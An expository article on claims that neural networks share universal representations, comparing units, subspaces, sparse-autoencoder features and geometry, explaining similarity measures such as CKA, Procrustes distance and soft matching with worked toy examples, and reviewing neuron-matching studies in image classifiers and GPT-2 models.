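# Same neurons, same subspaces, same features or same geometry: what claims of universal neural representations show

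## What it means for two networks to share a representation

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number, called its activation, for every input. Together, a layer's activations are the network's representation of the input at that layer. Training adjusts the connections between units, starting from random values, so two networks with the same design and training data still end up with different connections. Many researchers have nevertheless reported that such networks learn the same representation.

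Units in two networks can't be matched by their position in a layer, because their order is arbitrary. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that shuffling a layer's units and rearranging their outgoing connections to match produces a network that computes exactly the same function. Li and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points, or seeds, and the copies labelled between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. The four networks could have reached such similar scores by finding the same features, or by finding quite different features that work equally well. To tell which, one has to look inside the layers and decide beforehand what would count as the same.

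### The activation table

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit. In an invented example, three networks, A, B and C, each have a layer of two units and receive the same four photographs.

| Photograph | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
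| a cat | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| a car | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| a cat on a car | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| an empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit is one column. A1 responds to cats and A2 to cars.

A direction is a weighted sum of units, and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Neither unit in network C separates cats from cars by itself, but the direction 0.8 × C1 − 0.6 × C2 has the values 5, 0, 5 and 0 on the four photographs, the same values as A1.

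A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a group of units or directions. The two units of A and the two units of C span the same subspace because C1 = 0.8 × A1 + 0.6 × A2 and C2 = −0.6 × A1 + 0.8 × A2, and A1 and A2 can likewise be written as weighted sums of C1 and C2.

The geometry of the inputs is the arrangement of the rows. In all three networks, the cat is 5 units from the cat on a car and about 7.1 units from the car alone.

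Unlike A1, units in real layers often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate these mixtures. It takes one row of the activation table and computes a strength for each direction in a large dictionary, keeping only a few strengths above zero. It then rebuilds the row by multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results. A dictionary feature is one of these directions, together with its strength on each input. On network C, a successful SAE would find the cat direction, with strengths 5, 0, 5 and 0.

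The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract features from a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the layer had 512 neurons and the dictionary had more than 4,000 features.

Networks A and B share a representation on any reasonable reading, since swapping the two columns of B gives the table of A. Whether A and C share one depends on what we compare. No unit of C is a cat detector, and the highest correlation between A1 and any unit of C is 0.8. But A and C have the same subspace and the same distances, and the cat direction is also present in C.

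Two networks can match unit for unit and still differ in geometry. Take a fourth network, D, that is a copy of A except that the first unit's activation is four times as large. Every unit of D correlates perfectly with its partner in A, because correlation does not depend on scale. But in A the cat is at distance 5 from both the cat on a car and the empty street, while in D those distances are 5 and 20. A score's invariances, the changes that leave it unaffected, determine which of these differences it can detect.

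### Four levels of sameness

Two networks share units if single units in one have single counterparts in the other that respond to the same inputs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found such counterparts for 1–5% of the neurons in language models that differed only in their random seed.

Two networks share a subspace when a group of units in one spans the same set of weighted sums as a group in the other, whether or not the units match one by one. Li and colleagues concluded that their networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the specific units that span them. In their hypothetical example, one network uses six units to cover a subspace of human faces and another uses five. A one-to-one matching would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one, although both networks cover faces equally well.

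Two networks share dictionary features if sparse autoencoders trained on them find features that are active on the same inputs. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs features in this way across several language models.

Two networks share a geometry if they arrange the same inputs similarly, so that inputs close together in one are close together in the other. The best-known claim of this kind comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between inputs in increasingly similar ways.

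### The universality claim

In interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, this kind of sameness is usually called universality. Li and colleagues had earlier called it convergent learning. Olah and colleagues then made universality one of three founding claims for their field: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "circuit" to mean a set of features and the connections between them. They modelled their three claims on the three that Theodor Schwann made about living cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong, and they said that their own claims were speculative too.

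Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Units that detect curves, and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, had appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, residual networks and other vision models, including models trained on a different set of photographs. Better evidence, they wrote, would require characterising a feature and then showing that the same feature forms in many models, with the same pattern of connections around it. Correlation between units would not be enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate strongly and still be different features.

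Later authors have used "universality" in several senses, which Gurnee and colleagues sorted into four. Functional universality means that two networks, or parts of networks, give the same outputs for the same inputs, such as the same predictions of the next word. Algorithmic universality means that they compute those outputs by the same steps, for instance if every transformer (the standard design for language models) that learns to sort strings learns the same sorting algorithm. Representational universality is the degree to which their representations contain similar information, such as a word's absolute position in the text. Implementation universality means that individual components in different models carry out the same specialised computation, as with neurons that respond to French text. Gurnee and colleagues add that all four are usually matters of degree, and that a claim about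 any of them needs to state how the models differ. Two models may differ only in seed, or also in size, data or training objective, and agreement across seeds is the minimum to expect.

Gurnee and colleagues place their search for matching neurons under implementation. Subspaces and geometry fall under representational universality. Dictionary features fit neither heading well, because a feature is a direction that a second network learns, not a component of the model, although researchers often treat it as one.

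Functional agreement is weak evidence for the other three. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* gives an example from transformers that compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family use a consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) write the relevant signal. In models from other families, the same information emerges much earlier and is spread over many components.

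Recent papers still define the universality hypothesis differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, define it as the claim that networks converge on similar algorithms for similar tasks. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) defines it as convergence on a common set of concepts and circuits. Lan and colleagues define it as convergence towards similar representations of concepts, and credit this definition to Huh and colleagues. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds a distinction that applies to all three definitions, between the claim that all well-optimised systems share at least some representations and the claim that only some systems share some of them.

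### How the levels run together

Researchers have mixed these levels since they first asked the question. Li and colleagues defined convergent learning as convergence to features that are either "individually similar" or have subsets that span similar subspaces. Olah and colleagues cited highly correlated neurons and similar hidden-layer representations in one sentence as support for universality. Huh and colleagues measured the geometry of inputs, but their supporting evidence also includes "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

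Lan and colleagues are more careful, but their result also needs careful interpretation. Their hypothesis allows SAEs on different models to learn different features, as long as the spaces those features span are similar up to a rotation. They paired features by their activations, then compared how the paired features are arranged relative to one another in each model. This is a comparison of geometry, but the points are features rather than inputs, and a high score does not mean that the two dictionaries contain the same features. They also acknowledge that many subsets of the feature spaces are dissimilar.

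A recent, prominent example is the review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). It reports that networks with different seeds, widths, architectures, objectives and even modalities learn similar representations, and that this similarity grows with size and performance. The evidence it cites includes comparisons of geometry and stitching experiments, which feed one network's activations into another through a learned map. A few sentences later, the review says that the similarity "can extend to the level of individual neurons". This wording suggests that the same kind of similarity sometimes also holds between individual neurons. But the neuron studies measured something different, and networks A and C show that two layers can have identical geometry without any matching units.

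Simon and colleagues do warn that apparent convergence depends crucially on the comparison metric. They cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which found that after a correction for chance agreement, the convergence in global similarity largely disappears while agreement about near neighbours remains. One of the ten open problems Simon and colleagues list is in what sense differently trained models learn similar representations at all.

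### What is at stake

The practical question is whether an explanation of one model holds for the next. Olah and colleagues write that if universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that if every model has its own circuits, studying them in detail by hand makes less sense, and effort would be better spent on automated methods.

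How much a finding about one network tells us about another depends on the level at which they share a representation. Suppose a researcher has established that unit A1 in network A detects cats. In network B, the same finding holds for unit B2. In network C, no single unit detects cats but one direction does, and the researcher must find the map between A and C before using the finding there. If the researcher knew only that A and C place roughly the same photographs close together, they could not infer anything about a particular unit or direction in C.

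A mechanism can match across models in some respects and differ in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models may correspond: their function, when they develop during training, their position in the network, their relations to other components, and the region of weight space or activation space they occupy. Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment. The tests covered small language models of four sizes, with nine seeds each. The heads tended to emerge around the thousandth training step in all four sizes, but their position varied considerably more than their timing.

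Whether models share dictionary features matters partly for practical reasons, because practitioners normally train a new SAE for each model and describe its features from scratch. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from different families. It kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieve, and descriptions of its features transferred between models. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), a single dictionary of 32,768 features was used for four models and then for a fifth that was not part of its training. On matched inputs, about 60% of the features active in either model of a pair were active in both, and the overlap was no lower for pairs that included the fifth model.

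These results are useful to anyone who wants one set of labels for many models. They are weaker evidence that networks arrive at the same features on their own, because in both projects the researchers trained translation layers to map the models into a common space. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. They note that when others trained dictionaries separately and matched them afterwards, only a minority of the features had a match.

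## How the allowed transformation decides what a match shows

Any comparison between two networks has to disregard the arbitrary order of their units, and most measures disregard much more. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes what a measure disregards as a set of allowed transformations. Two representations with activation tables X and Y count as equivalent if Y = XT for some allowed T, where T is a matrix that replaces each unit with a weighted sum of units. A perfect score on such a measure shows only that an allowed T exists.

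The set of allowed transformations is therefore part of the claim. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a larger set leaves fewer properties unchanged, so fewer properties can count as shared. For example, if the set contains every rotation, no statement about a single unit carries over from one network to the networks that count as equivalent to it.

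### From reorderings to linear maps

Three sets of transformations matter most, and each contains the one before it. A permutation only reorders the units. A rotation, which here includes reflections, can mix units but keeps every distance and angle between inputs. It is any matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix. An invertible linear map can mix units in any way that a second linear map can undo, so it may stretch the table in one direction and squeeze it in another. In the photograph example, network B is a permutation of A, and C is a rotation of A. Network D, with one unit four times as large, is an invertible linear map of A but not a rotation.

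Williams and colleagues require the set of allowed transformations to be a group, meaning it includes the transformation that leaves the table unchanged, the reverse of every transformation, and the result of applying any two in succession. Without reverses, X could match Y while Y failed to match X. Layers of different widths need preparation, such as padding the narrower table with columns of zeros. Soft matching, which is related to permutation matching, avoids this step by dividing a unit's match among several partners.

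A network's architecture determines the smallest set of transformations a comparison must allow. Reordering units never changes what a network computes, so every set must include the permutations. Some parts of a network can also be transformed in other ways without changing what it computes. In a transformer's attention heads, vectors called queries are multiplied with vectors called keys, so any invertible linear map of the queries can be cancelled by a corresponding map of the keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles and lengths among a model's keys are not properties of the function the model computes. These maps do not affect the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, so they are no reason to avoid comparing angles there.

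### Four measures and their formulas

The four formulas below apply when both tables describe the same inputs and each unit's average has been subtracted from its column. The size of a table, ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The strictest of the four pairs each unit with exactly one partner, choosing the pairing with the highest average correlation. For p units,

best one-to-one correlation = (1/p) × max over pairings π of Σⱼ corr(xⱼ, y_π(j)),

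where xⱼ is unit j of X and y_π(j) is its partner in Y.

Procrustes distance permits rotations. It is the gap that remains after the best rotation of one table onto the other:

Procrustes distance = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖.

The squared distance equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, so computing it requires no search. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular axes.

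Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids fitting a map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. In its linear form, one computes the dot product of every pair of rows within each network, which gives each network a table of similarities between inputs. One then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum equals ‖YᵀX‖², the total of the squared dot products between every unit of X and every unit of Y, and dividing by the tables' own sizes puts the score between 0 and 1:

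linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

Rotating a table does not change the dot products between its rows, so it does not change CKA. Multiplying the whole table by one number does not change CKA either, but it does change Procrustes distance unless both tables are first scaled to the same norm.

Linear regression permits any linear map W, and asks what share of the variance in Y the best weighted sums of X's units reproduce:

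linear fit R² = 1 − (min over W of ‖Y − XW‖²) / ‖Y‖².

The fit depends on which table is used to predict the other. If Y consists of one of X's two units, X predicts Y perfectly, but Y cannot predict the unit it lacks. Kornblith and colleagues also note that applying any invertible linear map to the predicting table leaves the score unchanged, but applying one to the predicted table can change it.

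### Two units and four inputs

Four small networks show how these measures can give different results. Each has two units and receives the same four inputs. Each network is named here after the shape its activations form when plotted as points.

| Input | Square | Diamond | Rectangle | Rhombus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (10, 1) | (14.1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (10, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
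| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (−10, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−10, −1) | (−14.1, 0) |

Diamond is Square rotated by 45 degrees. Rectangle is Square with its first unit multiplied by 10, and Rhombus is Diamond with its first unit multiplied by 10. Comparing each of the three with Square gives these scores:

| Measure | Diamond | Rectangle | Rhombus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-to-one correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
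| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Linear fit R² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of two nearest neighbours kept | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last row gives the average share of each input's two closest inputs in Square that are still among its two closest in the other network. In Rhombus, inputs 2 and 3 have moved next to each other, so each loses one of its former neighbours. The resulting 0.75 is only slightly above chance, because picking two of the three other inputs at random would give 0.67 on average.

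### What one match implies about another

The three sets are nested, so two tables that match exactly under a strict set also match under any looser one, where the same T is still allowed. Tables that don't match exactly under a loose set therefore can't match under a stricter one. For example, if no linear map can turn one layer into another, the two layers can't match unit for unit.

Neither rule holds in reverse. Diamond matches Square under rotations but not unit for unit, as with network C in the photograph example. A researcher who saw only the CKA of 1 could not tell Diamond from an exact copy of Square.

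Real networks seldom match exactly, so it is useful to measure how far apart they are. Williams and colleagues define the distance as the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over the allowed transformations T. Permutations give one distance, and rotations give another, called the Procrustes distance. Allowing more transformations can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the rotation distance between two networks never exceeds their permutation distance. From Square to Diamond, the permutation distance is 2.16 and the rotation distance is 0. From Square to Rectangle, both distances are 18.

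Linear maps don't fit this scheme directly. For the distance to be symmetric and consistent, every T has to preserve distances, and rotations are the only linear maps that do. Williams and colleagues therefore whiten each table first, transforming it so that its units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then look for the best rotation. Whitening makes Square and Rectangle identical. Varying the amount of whitening from none to full gives a continuous range of measures between rotations and linear maps.

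Their distances also satisfy the triangle inequality, so two networks close to a third can't be far from each other. This matters for claims about whole populations of networks. A common score based on canonical correlation, a method that pairs up weighted sums of units, violated the inequality for about 10% of the network pairs they sampled from a large collection of image classifiers, and for about 1.5% of pairs of mouse brain regions.

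### Why matching units can have different geometry

Rectangle's units correlate perfectly with Square's, but its CKA with Square is only 0.71. As with network D in the photograph example, correlation does not detect the change in one unit's scale. The best one-to-one correlation in effect allows units to be permuted and each unit to be rescaled separately. These transformations are all invertible linear maps, but they are not all rotations, so the result does not contradict the first rule. A perfect one-to-one correlation therefore guarantees a perfect linear fit, but not a high CKA or a small Procrustes distance.

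The gap can be much wider than in the example. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance and a second layer is a copy with one unit's activations multiplied by 10, every unit correlates perfectly with its copy, but the CKA is 0.20.

Ignoring the scale of individual units makes sense because that scale can be arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Square and Rectangle could therefore be the same layer of the same network with its units scaled differently.

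Kornblith and colleagues show that a measure that ignores both rotations and the scale of each unit has to ignore every invertible linear map. Any such map is equivalent to a rotation, a separate stretch of each axis, and another rotation, so a measure unaffected by each step is unaffected by all three together. The six main groups of transformations in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues do not include the rescaling of single units, so its table of invariances doesn't show that correlation matching and CKA differ in this respect. The survey does mention variants of Procrustes distance and CKA designed for the symmetries of ReLU networks.

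### Why scores from different measures cannot be ranked

The score 0.71 appears four times in the table, in the correlation row because units are mixed and in the CKA row because one unit has much larger variance. So if two networks had a CKA of 0.9 and a one-to-one correlation of 0.6, this would not show that they share geometry more than they share units.

Even two measures with the same allowed transformations can disagree. Procrustes distance can be turned into a similarity score by scaling both tables to size 1 and summing the singular values of XᵀY. Like CKA, this score is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling and equals 1 for a perfect match. Yet when Rectangle is compared with Square, this score is 0.77 and CKA is 0.71. If Rectangle's first unit were only twice as large as Square's, the scores would be 0.95 and 0.86. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models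 and Brains* (2024) attributes the disagreement to the formulas. CKA sums the squared singular values, while the Procrustes-type score sums the values themselves, so directions with high variance count for more in CKA. According to *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023), the two scores can differ by a factor of two to three for the same pair of networks, and the bounds that connect them are loose.

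When a linear fit is scored by variance explained, units that vary more count more. A network consisting only of Rectangle's first unit predicts 99% of Rectangle's variance, although it carries no information about the second unit. It predicts only 50% of Square's variance, because Square's two units have equal variance.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) scores different maps on a common scale. It fits a soft matching, a rotation or an unrestricted linear map, and in each case reports the average correlation between the mapped units and their targets. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it also changes what the rotation score measures. The best rotation of Square onto Rectangle leaves Square unchanged, and the average correlation is 1. Because the last step is again a correlation, the score does not reflect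 the difference in geometry that affects both CKA and Procrustes distance.

### When a linear match does imply matching units

A loose match at a single layer does not imply a stricter one, but loose matches at two consecutive layers can. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove this in *Contravariance Theory* for the values that enter each layer's nonlinearity, such as ReLU. If two networks match up to a linear map and a constant shift at one layer and again at the next, then each unit that the task uses in the first of these layers matches a unit of its own in the other network, up to order and scale. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input is positive for some data and negative for other data, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight.

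Suppose the activations of Square and Diamond are inputs to a ReLU. Before the ReLU, a linear map turns one exactly into the other. Afterwards, Square's rows are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), while Diamond's are (1.41, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, 0). The best linear map from Square to Diamond, with a constant shift allowed, then explains only two thirds of the variance. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it treats the units' axes differently from all other directions, and a linear map can no longer fully undo the rotation between Square and Diamond.

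The theorem guarantees a match for a share of the units equal to the fewest units a network of that design could use to solve the task, divided by the width of the layer. If a task needs 50 units and the layer has 500, the guarantee covers 10% of them. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks solve a hard enough task with few units to spare, and their last layers match up to a linear map, then all their earlier layers do too, and the networks therefore match unit for unit. They conclude from the two results that the choice of measure matters little for hard enough tasks. This conclusion does not extend to networks with many more units than their task requires.

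### Dictionary features

The chain orders claims about activation tables. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds a second table, which records how strongly each of its features activates on each input. Yao and colleagues find that different transformations are harmless for the two tables.

Rotating the activations and the SAE's dictionary directions together leaves the reconstruction error and the feature strengths unchanged. Other linear maps change how much each error adds to the loss. An SAE that ignored the second unit would lose half the variance on Square but only 1% on Rectangle. So even when a linear map fits two layers perfectly, training can favor different features in their SAEs.

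One can mix the strengths of an SAE's features and adjust the dictionary so that the rebuilt activations stay the same. But mixing usually turns a few strong features into many weaker ones, which SAE training penalises. Only reordering features or flipping their signs leaves the usual penalty unchanged, so features have something close to the privileged axes that units have.

No single set of transformations covers both unit matching and feature matching. Each dictionary also comes from its own training run, so even a perfect match of units between two networks does not guarantee that separately trained dictionaries will agree. A matched pair of features is evidence that one pattern of activity occurs in both networks, but it does not establish whether the rest of their activations match.

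### Nearest neighbours

Lists of nearest neighbours depend only on which distances are smaller than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges comparisons of geometry by how much information each one uses. The distances determine their order, that order determines how the other inputs rank by distance from each input, and those rankings determine the neighbour lists. Two representations that agree on all distances therefore also agree on neighbours.

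Neighbour lists fall outside the chain because some of the changes that preserve them are not linear. Suppose one network places its inputs at equal steps along a straight line and another places them at equal steps around a half circle. Every input has the same neighbours in both, but no linear map turns the line into the half circle. Shi and colleagues note that changing the distances without changing their order leaves the neighbour lists intact but can lower CKA.

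Some linear maps, however, change the neighbour lists. Multiplying one unit by 10 preserves every neighbour when it turns Square into Rectangle, but changes some when it turns Diamond into Rhombus. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that measures based on the order of distances are unaffected by rotation, by shifting all the inputs together and by uniform scaling, but can change when the axes are scaled unequally. So a high neighbour score doesn't imply a high CKA or a good linear fit, and a perfect linear fit doesn't imply a high neighbour score.

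### What it costs to ignore every linear map

The next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map, which is a reason to use a similarity score that is unaffected by all such maps. Kornblith and colleagues showed that this choice fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. If two tables each have as many linearly independent units as inputs, the score gives both exactly the same similarity to any third table, whatever the networks have learned.

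To reproduce one unit of another network on n inputs, a weighted sum must match n values, and with n or more independent units it has enough free weights to match them all. If a network has four units whose activations on the example's four inputs are random numbers, a linear map from those units will almost certainly reproduce both units of Square exactly. Kornblith and colleagues prove the general case by adding rows to each table until it is square and invertible, so that some invertible map always transforms one table into the other.

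This is a practical problem for image models, where convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters at every position in an image) can have more units than there are training images. Testing a fitted map on inputs not used to fit it will expose the failure. Using more inputs also helps, but Williams and colleagues found that distances allowing a looser set of transformations needed more inputs to settle. One rotation-based distance, which counted every position in a convolutional layer as a separate unit, was still rising at 10,000 images.

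Kornblith and colleagues' second objection does not depend on the number of inputs. A measure that is unaffected by all linear maps discards how much variance each direction carries. They argue that this information is meaningful because gradient descent is sensitive to it and networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. They recommended measures that are unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but not by other linear maps, and tested CKA against the alternatives. For each layer of ten image classifiers that differed only in seed, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% and 10.6% for two scores based on canonical correlation.

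CKA's advantage did not carry over fully to transformers. On translation models, every measure identified layers reasonably well. A canonical correlation score was right 87.8% of the time, against 78.6% for linear CKA, at one of the four points where Kornblith and colleagues read out activations. The test also favours measures that can tell layers of one network apart. If two neighbouring layers contain the same weighted sums in different proportions, a measure that ignores proportions should rate them as equivalent. A poor result therefore counts against using linear fit to find corresponding layers, but not against using it to test whether one layer's units can be written as weighted sums of another's.

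## Matching individual neurons

The claim that networks share individual neurons is the easiest of the four to test directly. A researcher runs the same inputs through two networks, correlates the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other, and looks for highly correlated pairs. The result depends on how the researcher chooses pairs from these correlations and how high a correlation they expect between networks that share no neurons.

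### From correlations to pairs

Suppose networks P and Q have three units each, with these correlations between them:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| P2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Greedy matching pairs each unit of P with its most correlated unit in Q, even if that unit already has a match. P1 and P2 both get Q1, P3 gets Q2, and the average correlation is 0.8. If it starts from Q instead, Q1 gets P1, Q2 and Q3 both get P3, and the average is 0.73.

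One-to-one matching, which allows each unit only one partner, pairs P1 with Q1, P2 with Q2 and P3 with Q3, for an average of 0.6. P2 correlates strongly with Q1, but the best overall pairing matches Q1 with P1 and leaves P2 with Q2, to which it is only weakly related. Li and colleagues point out that the one-to-one total can never exceed the greedy total.

Some studies keep a pair only if the two units are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning each is the other's best match. In the example, P1 and Q1 meet this condition, as do P3 and Q2. P2 and Q3 have no partner.

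A high greedy average means that most units of P have a counterpart in Q, though several may share the same one, whereas a high one-to-one average means that one layer is close to a reordering of the other.

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend it to unequal widths with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material between two sets of places at the lowest total cost. Each unit of X starts with an equal share of one unit of material, and each unit of Y has to receive an equal share. A unit may split what it sends among several partners. If w_ij is the amount that goes from unit i of X to unit j of Y,

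soft matching correlation = max over w of Σᵢⱼ w_ij × corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where no w_ij is negative, the amounts leaving each unit of X add up to 1/N_x, and the amounts reaching each unit of Y add up to 1/N_y. N_x and N_y are the widths of the two layers. When the widths are equal, splitting brings no advantage, and the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

Khosla and Williams use three small networks to show why greedy matching is a poor substitute. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common. Z's six units are copies of the units of X and Y. Greedy matching scores X against Y at 0, but it scores both X against Z and Y against Z at 1. A wide enough layer can therefore look similar to any other layer. Soft matching scores X against Z at 0.5, because it has to use all of Z's units equally and half of them are unrelated to X. The drawback is that two layers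 of equal width can also score 0.5 if each unit has only a moderate match.

### Four image classifiers from 2015

Li and colleagues applied greedy and one-to-one matching to image classifiers modelled on AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. They treated each channel of a convolutional layer as one unit, collected its activations at every position in every validation image, and compared units only within the same layer. They reported how many units of one network had no partner in a second network with a correlation above 0.5:

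| Layer | Units | Share with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

The shares come from one pair of the four networks Li and colleagues trained. Within conv1, units' correlations with their best match in the other network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had almost exact copies and others had no close counterpart. When they used mutual information instead of correlation, which also detects nonlinear dependence, seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. In the first two layers, a small group of units in one network could often predict a unit in the other about as well as the whole layer could.

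A unit without a close partner in this table is good evidence against a one-to-one match. A correlation above 0.5 is weaker evidence for a match, because Li and colleagues had no estimate of how strongly units would correlate if the networks shared none. For example, Square and Diamond from the previous section share no units, yet their units correlate at 0.71.

### Why a match needs a rotated baseline

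A unit can correlate well with a unit in another network even if the networks have no units in common. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will correlate to some degree by chance. And if the two layers being compared span the same subspace, each unit in one is a weighted sum of the units in the other, so it will usually correlate with some of them.

Gurnee and colleagues accounted for both effects in their study of GPT-2 models. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the second network by a random matrix, which for a wide layer acts approximately as a rotation. The rotated layer spans the same subspace and offers the same number of candidates, but its axes are arbitrary. They then scored each neuron by how much better it matched the real neurons than the rotated ones:

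excess correlation of neuron i = average over the other models of (highest correlation of i with any neuron − highest correlation of i with any rotated neuron).

If the neurons were no more special than other directions, the two terms would be about equal. For a layer of 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, each unit's highest correlation with any rotated unit averages about 0.25 after a random rotation. The baseline can be much higher if a few directions carry most of the layer's variance, since many rotated neurons then follow those directions.

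The main experiment used five copies of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seed. The neurons are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position in a text separately. Each copy has 98,304 of them. For each pair of models, Gurnee and colleagues compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, regardless of layer, and computed about 9.7 billion correlations over 100 million tokens (words and word fragments).

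Only 1,253 neurons in the first copy (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold has no principled basis. But a neuron's best correlation varied little between seeds. Across the four comparison models, the gap between its highest and lowest best correlation averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for those above the threshold. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth.

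Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share of universal neurons might fall as models grow, but leave the question open. Pythia-160M is evidence against size being the whole explanation, because it is much closer in size to GPT2-small than to GPT2-medium. Shi and colleagues point to another possibility, that the baseline rises faster with model size than the real matches do. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.45 would miss the threshold, even though one with 0.6 and 0.05 would pass. So a lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons match less closely.

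### What the matching neurons do

Compared with the rest, the neurons above the threshold have large weights and are usually silent but occasionally very active, which suggests that each has a specific function. The activations of the other neurons are distributed more like a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests to find what the matching neurons respond to. The most common type fires on one particular word or word fragment. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 English letters, the team found a universal neuron that fires on the letter itself and, less strongly, on tokens that begin with it.

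Many of these neurons have near duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that fire at the beginning of a text. Because excess correlation relies on greedy matching, all 105 could count as universal even if each of the other models had only one such neuron. The models therefore probably share well under 1,253 distinct single-neuron functions.

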